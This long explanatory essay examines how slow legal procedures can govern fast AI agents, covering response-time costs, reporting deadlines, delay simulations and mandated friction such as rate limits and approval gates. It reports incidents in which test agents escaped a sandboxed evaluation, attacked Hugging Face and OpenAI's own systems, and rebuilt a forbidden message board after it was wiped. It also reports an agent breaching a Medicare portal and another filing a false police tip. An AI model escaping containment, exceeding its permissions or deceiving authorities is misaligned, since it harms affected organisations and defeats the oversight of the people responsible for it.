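# Governing fast AI agents with slow legal institutions

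## Why legal procedures are slow, and what fast AI agents change

Courts, legislatures and regulators usually take weeks, months or years to reach a decision. Some of that time is wasted, but much of it is deliberate, because the law requires officials to announce their plans, listen to objections, give reasons and let somebody else check the result. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools or services, with a human approving few or none of them. It can send messages, place orders, move money or alter records, and it can complete thousands of these actions before an official has opened a case. Governing fast agents means keeping them under the control of institutions that cannot match their speed, without losing the protections that make those institutions slow.

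### In what sense an agent is fast

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes agents from the language models inside them. It describes a language model as a "copilot" that produces content on request, and an agent as an "autopilot" that pursues a goal. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. The AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill from US Senator Mark Warner, defines agents similarly. According to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review, the bill covers consumer programs that plan, act and use tools to finish a task. It would let users revoke an agent's authorization and require the agent to keep records of what it did.

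An agent's speed depends on how quickly it performs each act, how many copies of it run at once, and how many hours it works. The first may matter least. Developers can run many copies at once, and Kolt quotes an earlier observation that one trained system "can be duplicated as many times as desired". Agents can also work through nights, weekends and lunch breaks. A clerk who places one order a minute for eight hours places 480 orders a day. An agent working at the same pace around the clock places 1,440, and a hundred copies place 144,000. The copies are also likely to share their faults, so a hundred with the same instructions may all make the same mistake, unlike a hundred clerks.

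### The slow procedures

The main procedures differ in whom they slow down. The examples here are American, but most legal systems have something similar.

A US agency generally has to use notice and comment to make a binding rule. It publishes the proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before the rule is final. Comment periods often last 30 to 60 days, and the whole process can take years. Hearings are for decisions about a particular person or firm. Before an agency revokes a license, for instance, it tells the holder what it alleges, and the holder can present evidence to an official who has not prejudged the case. In an appeal, the losing side asks a higher body to check a decision for errors. The loser in a US federal civil case ordinarily has 30 days to file the notice that starts an appeal.

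An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. In an emergency, a federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, though the order lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case goes on, but the other side must be notified first, and the applicant has to show that irreparable harm is likely without it. A waiting period can delay an action without a judge's involvement. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal.

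Notice-and-comment rulemaking, hearings and appeals slow the government, while injunctions and waiting periods slow or stop the party whose conduct is in question. For fast AI agents, which side a procedure slows matters more than how many days it takes.

### What the delay is for

The best-known defense of slowness in American government comes from two essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Scholars generally attribute both to James Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed them. The essays defend the Senate, a second chamber whose members would serve long terms and whose consent every law would need. *The Federalist 62* (1788) warns that a single large assembly gives way to "sudden and violent passions". *The Federalist 63* (1788) adds that the public can also go wrong, and that a steadier body can then "suspend the blow" until reason returns. Its example is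 Athens, which decreed hemlock for citizens one day and statues for the same citizens the next.

Besides cooling tempers, slow procedures give lawmakers time to collect evidence and hear from the people who will bear the consequences. Madison thought that legislators who came from private life and served short terms would not know enough, and he cited the mass of repealing and amending laws as proof. Slow procedures also protect people from surprise. When laws change constantly, Madison wrote, no merchant or farmer can plan, and the advantage goes to "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few" who can watch each change and profit from it. This is an argument against answering fast agents with fast-changing rules, since the firms with the best software would probably adapt first.

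Gersen and Posner (2007) argue more generally in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that restrictions on when officials may legislate or regulate reduce agency problems, which arise when someone acting for another person has different interests and is hard to monitor. They say these rules also correct "deliberative pathologies", the ways in which group decisions go wrong. For example, a rule that the US House of Representatives adopted after the 2010 elections requires a bill's text to be available to members and the public for three days before a vote, which makes it harder for party leaders to pass something that nobody else has read. Notice and comment has a similar effect when a government agency makes a rule, because publishing the proposal lets legislators and affected groups see how the agency intends to use its power while they can still contest it.

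Madison conceded that the senate's check on legislation "may in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial". Fast AI agents may well be such an instance. The senate's delay protects people because a harmful bill cannot take effect while the senators deliberate. But an agent that is already running keeps acting while a regulator deliberates, so the delay restrains only the regulator.

Economics offers a way to put a price on this. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law as an investment that lawmakers can postpone but cannot fully undo, and whose benefits they cannot foresee with confidence. Waiting then has a value, because lawmakers may learn something that changes their minds, and a cost, because they forgo the law's benefits in the meantime. The same reasoning carries over to a decision about a running agent. Suppose *n* copies each complete *r* acts an hour, and each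 act does an average harm of *h*. An institution that studies the matter for *T* hours while the agents keep working pays

*n* × *r* × *h* × *T*

for whatever it learns. With 100 copies, 60 acts an hour, one dollar of harm per act and a 30-day study, the bill is $4.32 million. The agents do generate evidence as they run, so a high rate of activity may shorten the study, but only if somebody is collecting that evidence and reading it. If the agents stand still during the study, this cost disappears and a different one replaces it: the useful work they would have done. A preliminary injunction makes the same trade.

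### Delay that protects nobody

Some decisions are slow for reasons other than Madison's. A rough test is to ask what would be lost if the time were cut in half. Halving a comment period would leave some people unheard, but nobody would lose anything if a file sat unattended for half as long.

When an investigation stalls because an agency lacks engineers, the delay does not give anyone a better hearing. Enforcement of the European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, provides an example of understaffing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, had about 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. Independent experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice wanted 200 people working on the Act. Slow recruitment explains part of the shortfall, and pay explains more. Senior technical staff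 at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Other delays are strategic. Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, analyzed more than 11,000 rules from 150 US bureaus. Agencies hurried to lock in rules when the political climate suited them and held rules back when it did not, which weakened oversight by Congress, the president and the courts. Potter explains in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that the complexity of the rules does not account for this pattern. Choosing when to announce a decision is a milder tactic. Gersen and O’Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight?*, argue that it rarely conceals the decision but makes it harder for outsiders to monitor and respond.

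Outsiders can't always tell whether an agency's delay is justified. The agency may lack money or information, or may have more pressing work. Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later* discusses a paper by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who would give agencies plenty of room to make such judgments. They would still allow some legal redress when an agency's delay puts a whole statute out of operation.

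Friedman's *The Exploitation of Legal Delay* describes a different abuse of appeals. A legislature passes a law that it expects the Supreme Court to reject, enforces it for as long as the appeals last, then drops it and passes a slightly different one. A company running AI agents could do the same thing much more easily, by retiring one version after an adverse ruling and starting another with altered instructions. Whoever acts first benefits from the delay, even though every step of the procedure may be working as intended.

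### Two gaps, and a separate argument about slowing AI

Law lags behind AI in two ways that people often confuse. The operating-speed gap is the difference between how fast agents act and how fast an institution can decide about a particular act. The rule-updating gap is the difference between how fast a technology changes and how fast the rules governing it can change. Legal scholars often call this second gap the pacing problem.

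The AI Act's timetable illustrates the rule-updating gap. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, five months before OpenAI released Operator. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Some of the Act's main duties will begin more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

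Updating the law would not close the operating-speed gap, which is the difference between how fast agents act and how fast legal institutions apply their rules. Old fraud laws already cover an agent that sends out false invoices, but a court would still need months to rule on the invoices. An outdated rule can also be applied quickly, as when a bank's software blocks a payment in a fraction of a second under a rule that went out of date years ago. The discussion here focuses on the operating-speed gap because it persists even when the rules are good.

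Both gaps are separate from the question of whether to slow AI development. In 2023 an open letter coordinated by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts a wave of similar alarm about once a year since then, most recently in September 2026, after that July's security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People can consistently support a pause on training new models and oppose a compulsory one-hour wait before large payments, or the reverse, because the pause would not slow existing agents and the wait would not restrict training.

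### Why ordinary oversight may fail

Kolt approaches agents through the economics and law of delegation, in which a principal (the person who delegates) controls an agent through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. These tools were developed for human agents. Monitoring is already expensive when the agent is a person with specialist skills, and Kolt expects it to be far more expensive when software works at superhuman speed and scale, takes unintuitive steps and handles business decisions that are hard to evaluate. Human supervision also faces what Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom Kolt quotes, call a "basic tautological challenge", because people have to check systems built to outperform people. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they can fail in the same ways, and using them may encourage misplaced trust. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, someone still has to act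 on it.

Kolt sees the other weakness in enforcement. Human agents fear fines, prison and disgrace, but AI agents by default do not, so these penalties do not deter them. Terminating an AI agent remains possible, but it may be expensive if a business depends on the agent, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist. Kolt largely accepts that penalties can instead fall on the people who build and use the agent. This should make them more careful beforehand, but it does little during the hours when a badly configured agent is at work.

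Gardhouse and colleagues examine the emergency tools. An automatic kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so its designers must specify those events in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something they didn't specify. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may not exist once the agent has acted on the outside world. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Switching the agent off would have prevented further gifts but would not have recovered the console.

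Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to allow for human intervention, including a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this works only if people can follow the agent's behavior in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. They also find that although makers must design oversight measures, the organizations that use the systems have no clear obligation to implement them.

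These are good reasons to doubt that a stop button is enough, but they apply less to some safeguards than to others. A spending cap, for example, can limit overspending even if nobody predicted its cause. But someone must still choose the right quantity to cap, and an agent can do a lot of damage while spending little.

Some legal scholars think existing law needs only adjustment. Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, argues that targeted refinements to tort law, the law of compensation for harm, would handle most of the problems agents raise. He may well be right about who should pay afterwards, but that leaves open how to stop the harm while it is happening.

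### How urgent the problem is

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give grounds for a less hurried view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that the spread of AI lags behind its invention, partly for safety reasons. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious institutional reform, and they ask how drug testing could become faster.

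The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to, because they are describing the speed of different things. Kapoor and colleagues describe how long a society takes to reorganize itself around a technology, while Kolt is concerned with how quickly a system acts once it is switched on. Adoption can be slow across an economy even as a single company's agents do a great deal of damage in an afternoon.

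The two views imply different timetables. If Kolt and Gardhouse and colleagues are right, governments must settle who can stop an agent, and how, before organizations deploy it, because nobody will have time to create that power during an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change course "soon". If organizational change is the bottleneck, governments have longer to rebuild their institutions and can learn from early deployments. They should also put more effort into resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defense.

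How urgently a legal power to stop agents is needed depends largely on how readily organizations let agents act without approval. A hospital that requires a manager's signature on every purchase has its own check on its agents, but loses it when it drops the requirement to benefit from their speed. Slow adoption elsewhere may justify taking time over general legislation, but it does not help the suppliers and patients of a hospital that has already given its agents a budget and direct access to ordering systems. The power to stop those agents has to exist from the first day they can make purchases without approval.

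## Measuring the gap between an agent's speed and an institution's response

The power to stop an agent limits damage only if somebody uses it in time. Response time runs from when the harm starts to when an intervention takes effect, and has three parts. Detection lasts until a person or monitoring program recognizes that something is wrong. Decision lasts until somebody with the authority to act chooses what to do. Execution lasts until that choice takes effect, for instance when the last copy of the agent has shut down or the bank has blocked its payments.

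Measuring the parts of an institution's response separately is useful because spending money on one may not speed up the others. For example, a faster alarm helps a hospital little if its managers then spend a day arguing about who may suspend purchasing.

### Pricing a delay

The earlier formula for the cost of studying agents while they run also prices a slow response, once you split the average harm per act into the share of acts that are faulty and the loss from each. If the fault stays constant, the loss is roughly

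acts per hour × share faulty × loss per faulty act × response time

Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 purchasing agents that together make 6,000 payments an hour, averaging $200 each. A fault then sends 2% of the payments to the wrong accounts, which comes to 120 payments and $24,000 an hour. The group loses $1,152,000 if it takes 48 hours to respond and $2,000 if it takes five minutes. Each agent pays a supplier only about once every ten minutes, so the loss comes from the number of agents.

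Suppose the 48 hours consist of 40 hours before anyone notices, seven hours for managers to decide what to do, and one hour to shut the agents off. Halving the detection time would save $480,000, compared with $84,000 for halving the decision time.

A group that waits for unpaid suppliers to complain could easily take 40 hours to notice the problem, because 98% of the payments are fine. Checking a sample is much faster. If staff check a random 1% of payments, or 60 an hour, and recognize every bad one, they will find the first after 50 checks on average, or 50 minutes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need about 149 checks, or two and a half hours. Checking ten times as many payments an hour would cut that to 15 minutes but cost ten times as much. Staff would probably want to see two or three bad payments before raising the alarm, since one could be an ordinary clerical error.

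### Harm that spreads

The formula holds only if the fault affects the same share of payments throughout. Some faults spread, for example when an agent passes a bad instruction to other agents or writes a false record that they copy. If there is one faulty process at the start and the number doubles every ten minutes, there are 2^(*t*/10) after *t* minutes, which is 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two hours. If each process does harm at the same steady rate, about 98% of the two-hour total occurs in the second hour, and responding after 110 minutes instead of 120 halves the damage.

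A fault that starts in one purchasing agent and doubles every ten minutes reaches all 1,000 in about 100 minutes, when there are no agents left to affect. The group loses less than $6,000 in that time, because a single faulty agent misdirects only $24 an hour, and $24,000 an hour after that. Cutting the response time from 48 hours to 24 would still save a great deal of money, but it would be far too late to contain the fault. A response within half an hour would leave eight agents to repair instead of 1,000, which would also make execution quicker.

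### How long real responses have taken

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 carried out the attack.

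Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise, and AI models then analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. Staff first tried commercial models, but these blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then switched to a model they could download and run on the company's own servers.

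Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed, between July 9 and July 13. As a group, they averaged a modest rate of roughly 150 to 180 actions an hour, though they may have acted in bursts. The hypothetical purchasing fleet acts more than 30 times as often. The agents worked through a weekend, so their persistence probably mattered more than their pace. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

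When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that they were its own. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) puts the delay at four days, which matches the time from the disclosure, but it was seven days from the end of the intrusion on July 13. Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests continued, and on July 19 agents were breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face had protected itself, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents.

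OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that an internal team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, responders found signs of a serious compromise and took the affected service offline. But the tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

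The alarm on June 27 worked and people investigated it, but they did not grasp what it meant, so the delay came in deciding how to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag between the first visible signs and an understanding of their wider significance at about two months. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. However, stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because the later agents exploited a different flaw.

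Carrying out the shutdown was also slow. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after investigating an alert on July 19. It reported that all work involving the main model's family had been shut down by July 23, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29. This incident did end in a stop, but roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analyzed did not.

In two smaller incidents, public authorities took longer to find out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved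 murders, and the tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The loss formula does not suit the false tip, because the agent acted only once. The potential harm depended on how long investigators might rely on the tip, so a quick correction would have mattered even though there were no further actions to stop. Both cases also show that somebody usually has to notify a public authority before it can begin to decide, a step that a company dealing with its own agents can skip.

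### What reporting deadlines cover

Several laws set time limits for that notification. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to the makers of high-risk systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models. The last column of the table shows what the faulty purchasing fleet would lose within each time limit. These figures only give a sense of scale, since misdirected payments alone would not normally trigger these duties.

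| Law | Event | Latest time for the report | Fleet's loss in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness | $1,152,000 |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days after awareness | $5,760,000 |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness | $8,640,000 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | $576,000 |
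| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | $8,640,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns of it | $1,728,000 |

These are outer limits, and the AI Act requires the maker to report earlier once it has established a likely link between its system and the harm. Since the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, the Act's deadlines will probably have little effect before December 2027.

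Every deadline in the table runs from when the company discovers the incident. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time, and these rules give it little reason to look harder. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly on July 21, a day after it found the connection and sooner than any of these laws would require. The deadlines would not have shortened the time it took to find that connection. A report also does not stop an incident by itself, because the authority that receives it still has to decide what to do and may lack the power to do it.

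### When agents react to enforcement

The calculations so far assume that enforcement doesn't change how agents behave. If agents do respond to enforcement, there is another problem, because a delay can also change their behavior. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated this with 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behavior. More radical choices earned higher rewards unless they were punished. An authority calculated an alarm level from the agents' activity and became much more likely to punish once the alarm passed a threshold. With a delay of three steps, it used the alarm level from three steps earlier.

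Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with set probabilities and ignored the alarm. Reactive agents followed the latest alarm reading and had no memory. Learning agents kept running estimates of the reward from each choice, counting past punishments against it. The table gives the share of runs that ended in "runaway", with 50 runs per setting.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
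|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents became unstable abruptly as the delay grew. With a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were stable, but with three, 62% ran away. Itkin counted a run as runaway if radical agents exceeded 40% of the population at any point in its second half, but their average share over that period never rose above 30%. "Runaway" therefore overstates the result, since these populations swung widely without settling into permanent disorder.

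The swings occur because the authority acts on old readings of the population. When the reading is low, reactive agents turn radical at once. The reading takes a few steps to catch up, and punishment remains rare until it does. Punishment then becomes common and the agents become less radical, but the reading stays high for a while, so the authority keeps punishing a population that has already calmed down. When the reading falls, the cycle starts again. Fixed-policy agents never enter the cycle, and learning agents resist it somewhat because they remember being punished in earlier quiet spells.

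Itkin also worked out the tipping point for a simpler model with no network. Let *x* be the share of agents misbehaving, *a* the gain from misbehaving, *C* the cost of punishment, and *p* the chance of punishment, which rises with the share that the authority observes. With a delay of Δ, *x* changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*) × [*a* − *C* × *p*(the value of *x* a time Δ ago)]

At some share *x*₀ the expected punishment exactly cancels the gain, and the population can rest there. Small disturbances die out if the delay is shorter than

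π ÷ [2 × *C* × *x*₀(1 − *x*₀) × *p*′(*x*₀)]

where *p*′ measures how steeply the chance of punishment rises. Past that point, corrections arrive so late that they feed the swings instead of damping them. The formula implies that an authority which switches suddenly from tolerance to punishment can afford less delay than one which responds gradually. The network simulations agreed: with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16% under the gentlest response to 64% under the sharpest.

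Even perfect classification did not offset the effect of delay, because the authority was still acting on an old alarm reading. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) tested seven delays, each under four conditions that varied the level and type of classification error, including one with no errors. At each delay, the runaway rate was nearly the same in all four conditions. It was 6% for delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight.

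Itkin's runs show that accurate labels are not enough, but they do not show that inaccurate ones are harmless. Itkin calculated the alarm from the agents' actual behavior, and the classifier only affected how harshly the authority treated certain well-connected agents, so classification errors had little opportunity to cause instability. Even so, a classifier prone to false alarms more than doubled Itkin's index of the combined burden of missed dangers, wrongful suppression and control.

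Toy models like these can show that delay alone can destabilize an otherwise calm population. A regulator cannot use them to work out how many hours it has to respond, because a simulated step has no fixed length. The percentages also depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. Raising the runaway threshold from 30% to 50% lowers the reactive agents' runaway rate at a delay of 20 steps from 100% to 64%, although the ranking of the three kinds of agent stays the same. On a denser network, reactive agents ran away in 27% of runs even with no delay. Itkin cites an earlier class of models, studied by Iijima in 2012, whose equilibrium stays stable however long the delay. Both simulation papers are by the same independent researcher, and their agents are far simpler than anything built on a language model.

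The faulty purchasing fleet is most like the fixed-policy agents, since it misdirects the same 2% whether or not anyone is investigating. Delay makes that fault more expensive but not unstable. The simulations are more relevant where agents, or the companies running them, watch for enforcement and adjust. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after OpenAI wiped its test agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests resuming. That is only one adaptation to an intervention, well short of the repeated swings in the model.

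### Control as a feedback loop

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on simulation. They draw on cybernetics, the study of control systems, in which control requires a loop of observing a system, comparing its state with the intended one, and intervening when the two differ. The information has to arrive while an intervention can still change the outcome. If the system changes faster than the people in charge can understand it and act, they may keep their formal authority while "practical control disappears".

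One proposal mainly concerns the development of new models. It would have AI companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A slow check would not be treated as proof that control has been lost, because a thorough review may reasonably take longer than training. The concern is "review debt", where a company starts on the next system before resolving important questions about the last one.

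For an agent already at work, the useful comparison is between response time and the time until the harm becomes permanent. Suppose the hospital group's bank can recall a payment for 24 hours. If the group takes 48 hours to respond, it can recover the second day's misdirected payments but not the first day's, so it permanently loses $576,000 of the $1,152,000 misdirected. If it responds within 24 hours, it can recover everything. Cutting the response time from 24 hours to five minutes would then save only the trouble of recalling payments and the cost of paying suppliers late. If an agent publishes patients' medical records, the group has no such window, because nobody can reliably recall them.

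### Which part to shorten first

Most organizations should probably start with detection. If the hospital group installs checks that find the fault in five minutes instead of 40 hours, its loss before any recalls falls from $1,152,000 to $194,000, even if decision and execution take as long as before. If it instead makes the decision instantly but detects the fault no faster, it still loses $984,000. The police tip also supports starting with detection. For public authorities, detection includes prompt notification, as the Medicare breach illustrates.

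The order changes when alarms already work but nobody knows how to respond. An organization in that position should first settle what evidence requires a stop and who can order one. A faster alert on June 27 would probably have led OpenAI's on-call staff to the same conclusion sooner. The hospital group would be in the same position after fixing detection, because deciding would then take seven of the remaining eight hours.

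When a fault spreads or does severe damage within minutes, improving detection, decision or execution alone is not enough. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. To keep the purchasing fleet's loss to $2,000, all three steps must fit into five minutes. That leaves no time to find a manager, so somebody has to make the decision before the agents start work.

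For slower, steadier faults, the formula also shows how much a faster response is worth. Cutting an hour from the response saves the hospital group at most $24,000 per incident. If the group expects two such faults a year, it should pay at most $48,000 a year to cut that hour, and less if the bank can recall the payments or if faster alarms keep interrupting legitimate purchases.

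## Requiring delays and limits before an agent acts

If an institution cannot respond faster, the law can make an agent's actions take effect more slowly. Mandated friction is a legally required delay, rate limit or extra step that applies before an action takes effect, whether or not anything looks wrong. It gives people time to intervene, but it also slows harmless actions, which are nearly all of them. A hospital whose agents had to wait an hour before every purchase would lose much of the benefit of using them, so the first step is to decide which actions should wait.

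### Which acts should wait

An agent can act at once, wait for a set time, or wait until a person approves the act. The most useful test for choosing among these is whether anybody can undo the act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agreement between two organizations' agents is hard to reverse, because the other side may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. A delay adds little when an act is easy to reverse, such as a payment that the bank can still recall.

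Whether to delay an act also depends on its size and the number of people it affects, but neither is easy to judge from a single act. Copies of one agent tend to share its faults, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns that their mistakes may not cancel out. If 1,000 copies are likely to make the same $200 purchase in the same minute, the decision should be based on the $200,000 total, even though one such purchase looks too small to delay.

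However, waiting can also do harm, and how much varies widely. An hour's delay may matter a great deal to a patient but doesn't matter to a stationery supplier. The table applies these tests to the hospital group.

| Act by a purchasing agent | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering gloves from a regular supplier | Proceeds | The hospital can return them or order fewer next time |
| First payment to a new payee | Waits an hour | The money may be unrecoverable, but an hour rarely matters |
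| Changing a supplier's bank details | Needs approval | One wrong entry diverts every later payment |
| Sending patient records to an outside company | Needs approval | Nobody can reliably recall them |
| Emergency drug order from an unfamiliar supplier | Goes straight to an on-call pharmacist | Delay and error could both injure a patient |
| Canceling a payment that has not left | Proceeds | It usually reduces the risk |

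The agent should not do the sorting, because a faulty agent may misdescribe its own acts. A payment system can check whether the group has paid an account before, but it cannot easily check an agent's statement that an order is urgent. The emergency order in the table therefore goes to a pharmacist instead of skipping the wait.

### Ways to slow an agent

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model of trading software that separates an agent's decision from the action that follows. Approval rules, limits and supervisory checks come between the two, so agents that reach the same decision can differ sharply in the speed and scale of their actions. Delays and limits therefore don't require changing the AI model. A bank or an ordering system can impose them, and they will then work even on an agent that ignores its instructions.

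The hospital group's 1,000 agents make 6,000 payments an hour. To compare how each instrument would affect these payments, suppose that 300 of them go to new payees, including all 120 misdirected ones.

A **fixed delay** holds each of the 300 for an hour and then releases it unless somebody objects.

A **rate limit** restricts how many payments can leave in an hour. On a normal day, the group makes about 180 payments an hour to new payees, so a limit of 200 would rarely delay any. During the fault, 300 arrive each hour and only 200 leave. About 80 of those are bad, so the loss falls from $24,000 an hour to $16,000. The limit also creates a queue that grows by 100 payments an hour, an easy-to-spot sign that something has changed.

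**Batching** collects payments and releases them together, say on the hour. Staff can then compare them and may notice that 40 unrelated invoices name the same account. But a payment that arrives at 9:59 waits only a minute. To guarantee that every payment waits at least an hour, the system has to hold that one until the 11:00 batch.

A **cap on the number of agents** limits how far a fault can spread. With 100 agents working at the same pace, the loss could not exceed $2,400 an hour. The cap achieves little if each remaining agent works ten times as fast, so it needs a rate limit too.

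An **approval gate** holds an action until a person approves it. If each check takes two minutes, reviewing 300 payments an hour would require ten people, and reviewing 6,000 would require 200. Reid and colleagues recommend human review for high-consequence actions and acknowledge that it reduces speed and scale. People who approve hundreds of routine payments a day may also stop reading them.

If nobody reviews an act, it goes ahead when a delay ends, whereas a gate blocks it until someone approves it. Lawmakers who don't trust the reviewer to pay attention should prefer a gate for the worst acts, and accept that some good ones will never happen.

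### When a delay works

For a delay to prevent a steady loss completely, it has to be longer than the response time, and somebody has to use it. If the delay is shorter, the loss is roughly

loss per hour × (response time − delay)

A one-hour delay can prevent at most one hour's losses. If the response takes 45 minutes, no misdirected payment leaves the group. If it takes three hours, the group loses $48,000 instead of $72,000. If it takes 48 hours, as it originally did, the group still loses $1,128,000 of the $1,152,000 it would have lost without the delay.

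The intervention also has to cover payments already in the queue. After 45 minutes the queue contains 225 payments, 90 of them bad. If staff switch off the agents but leave the payment system running, those 90 payments will go out over the next hour and cost $18,000.

Separating out payments to new payees may help the group more than the delay does. During the fault, 40% of these payments are bad, compared with 2% of all payments. If staff checked one new-payee payment a minute, they would find the first bad one in two and a half minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes if they checked from all payments. Six checks would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if managers still need seven hours to decide and another hour to shut the agents down, about $170,000 will still go out.

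The calculation slightly overstates the rule's benefit because it assumes that the fault sends money to new payees. If the agents overpaid regular suppliers instead, every payment would go through immediately.

An average response time is also not enough to set the delay. A group that responds in 45 minutes on weekdays and ten hours on Sundays needs either a longer delay or someone on duty on Sundays.

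### Delays in fast markets

Financial exchanges offer the closest parallel to software agents, because trading programs already act far faster than people. The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber. In that time, its computers can detect that a share's price has changed elsewhere and update certain orders already waiting on the exchange before a faster trader exploits the old price. Such a short delay is enough because software makes these updates automatically.

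Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain why defenders need such help. When news makes a quoted price out of date, the trader who posted it tries to cancel while everyone else tries to trade at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so with ten equally fast traders, the one trying to cancel loses nine races out of ten.

Budish and colleagues studied two products that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York, using millisecond data from 2005 to 2011. Firms spent heavily on speed over this period. The typical chance to profit from a price difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, but the profit from each chance hardly changed.

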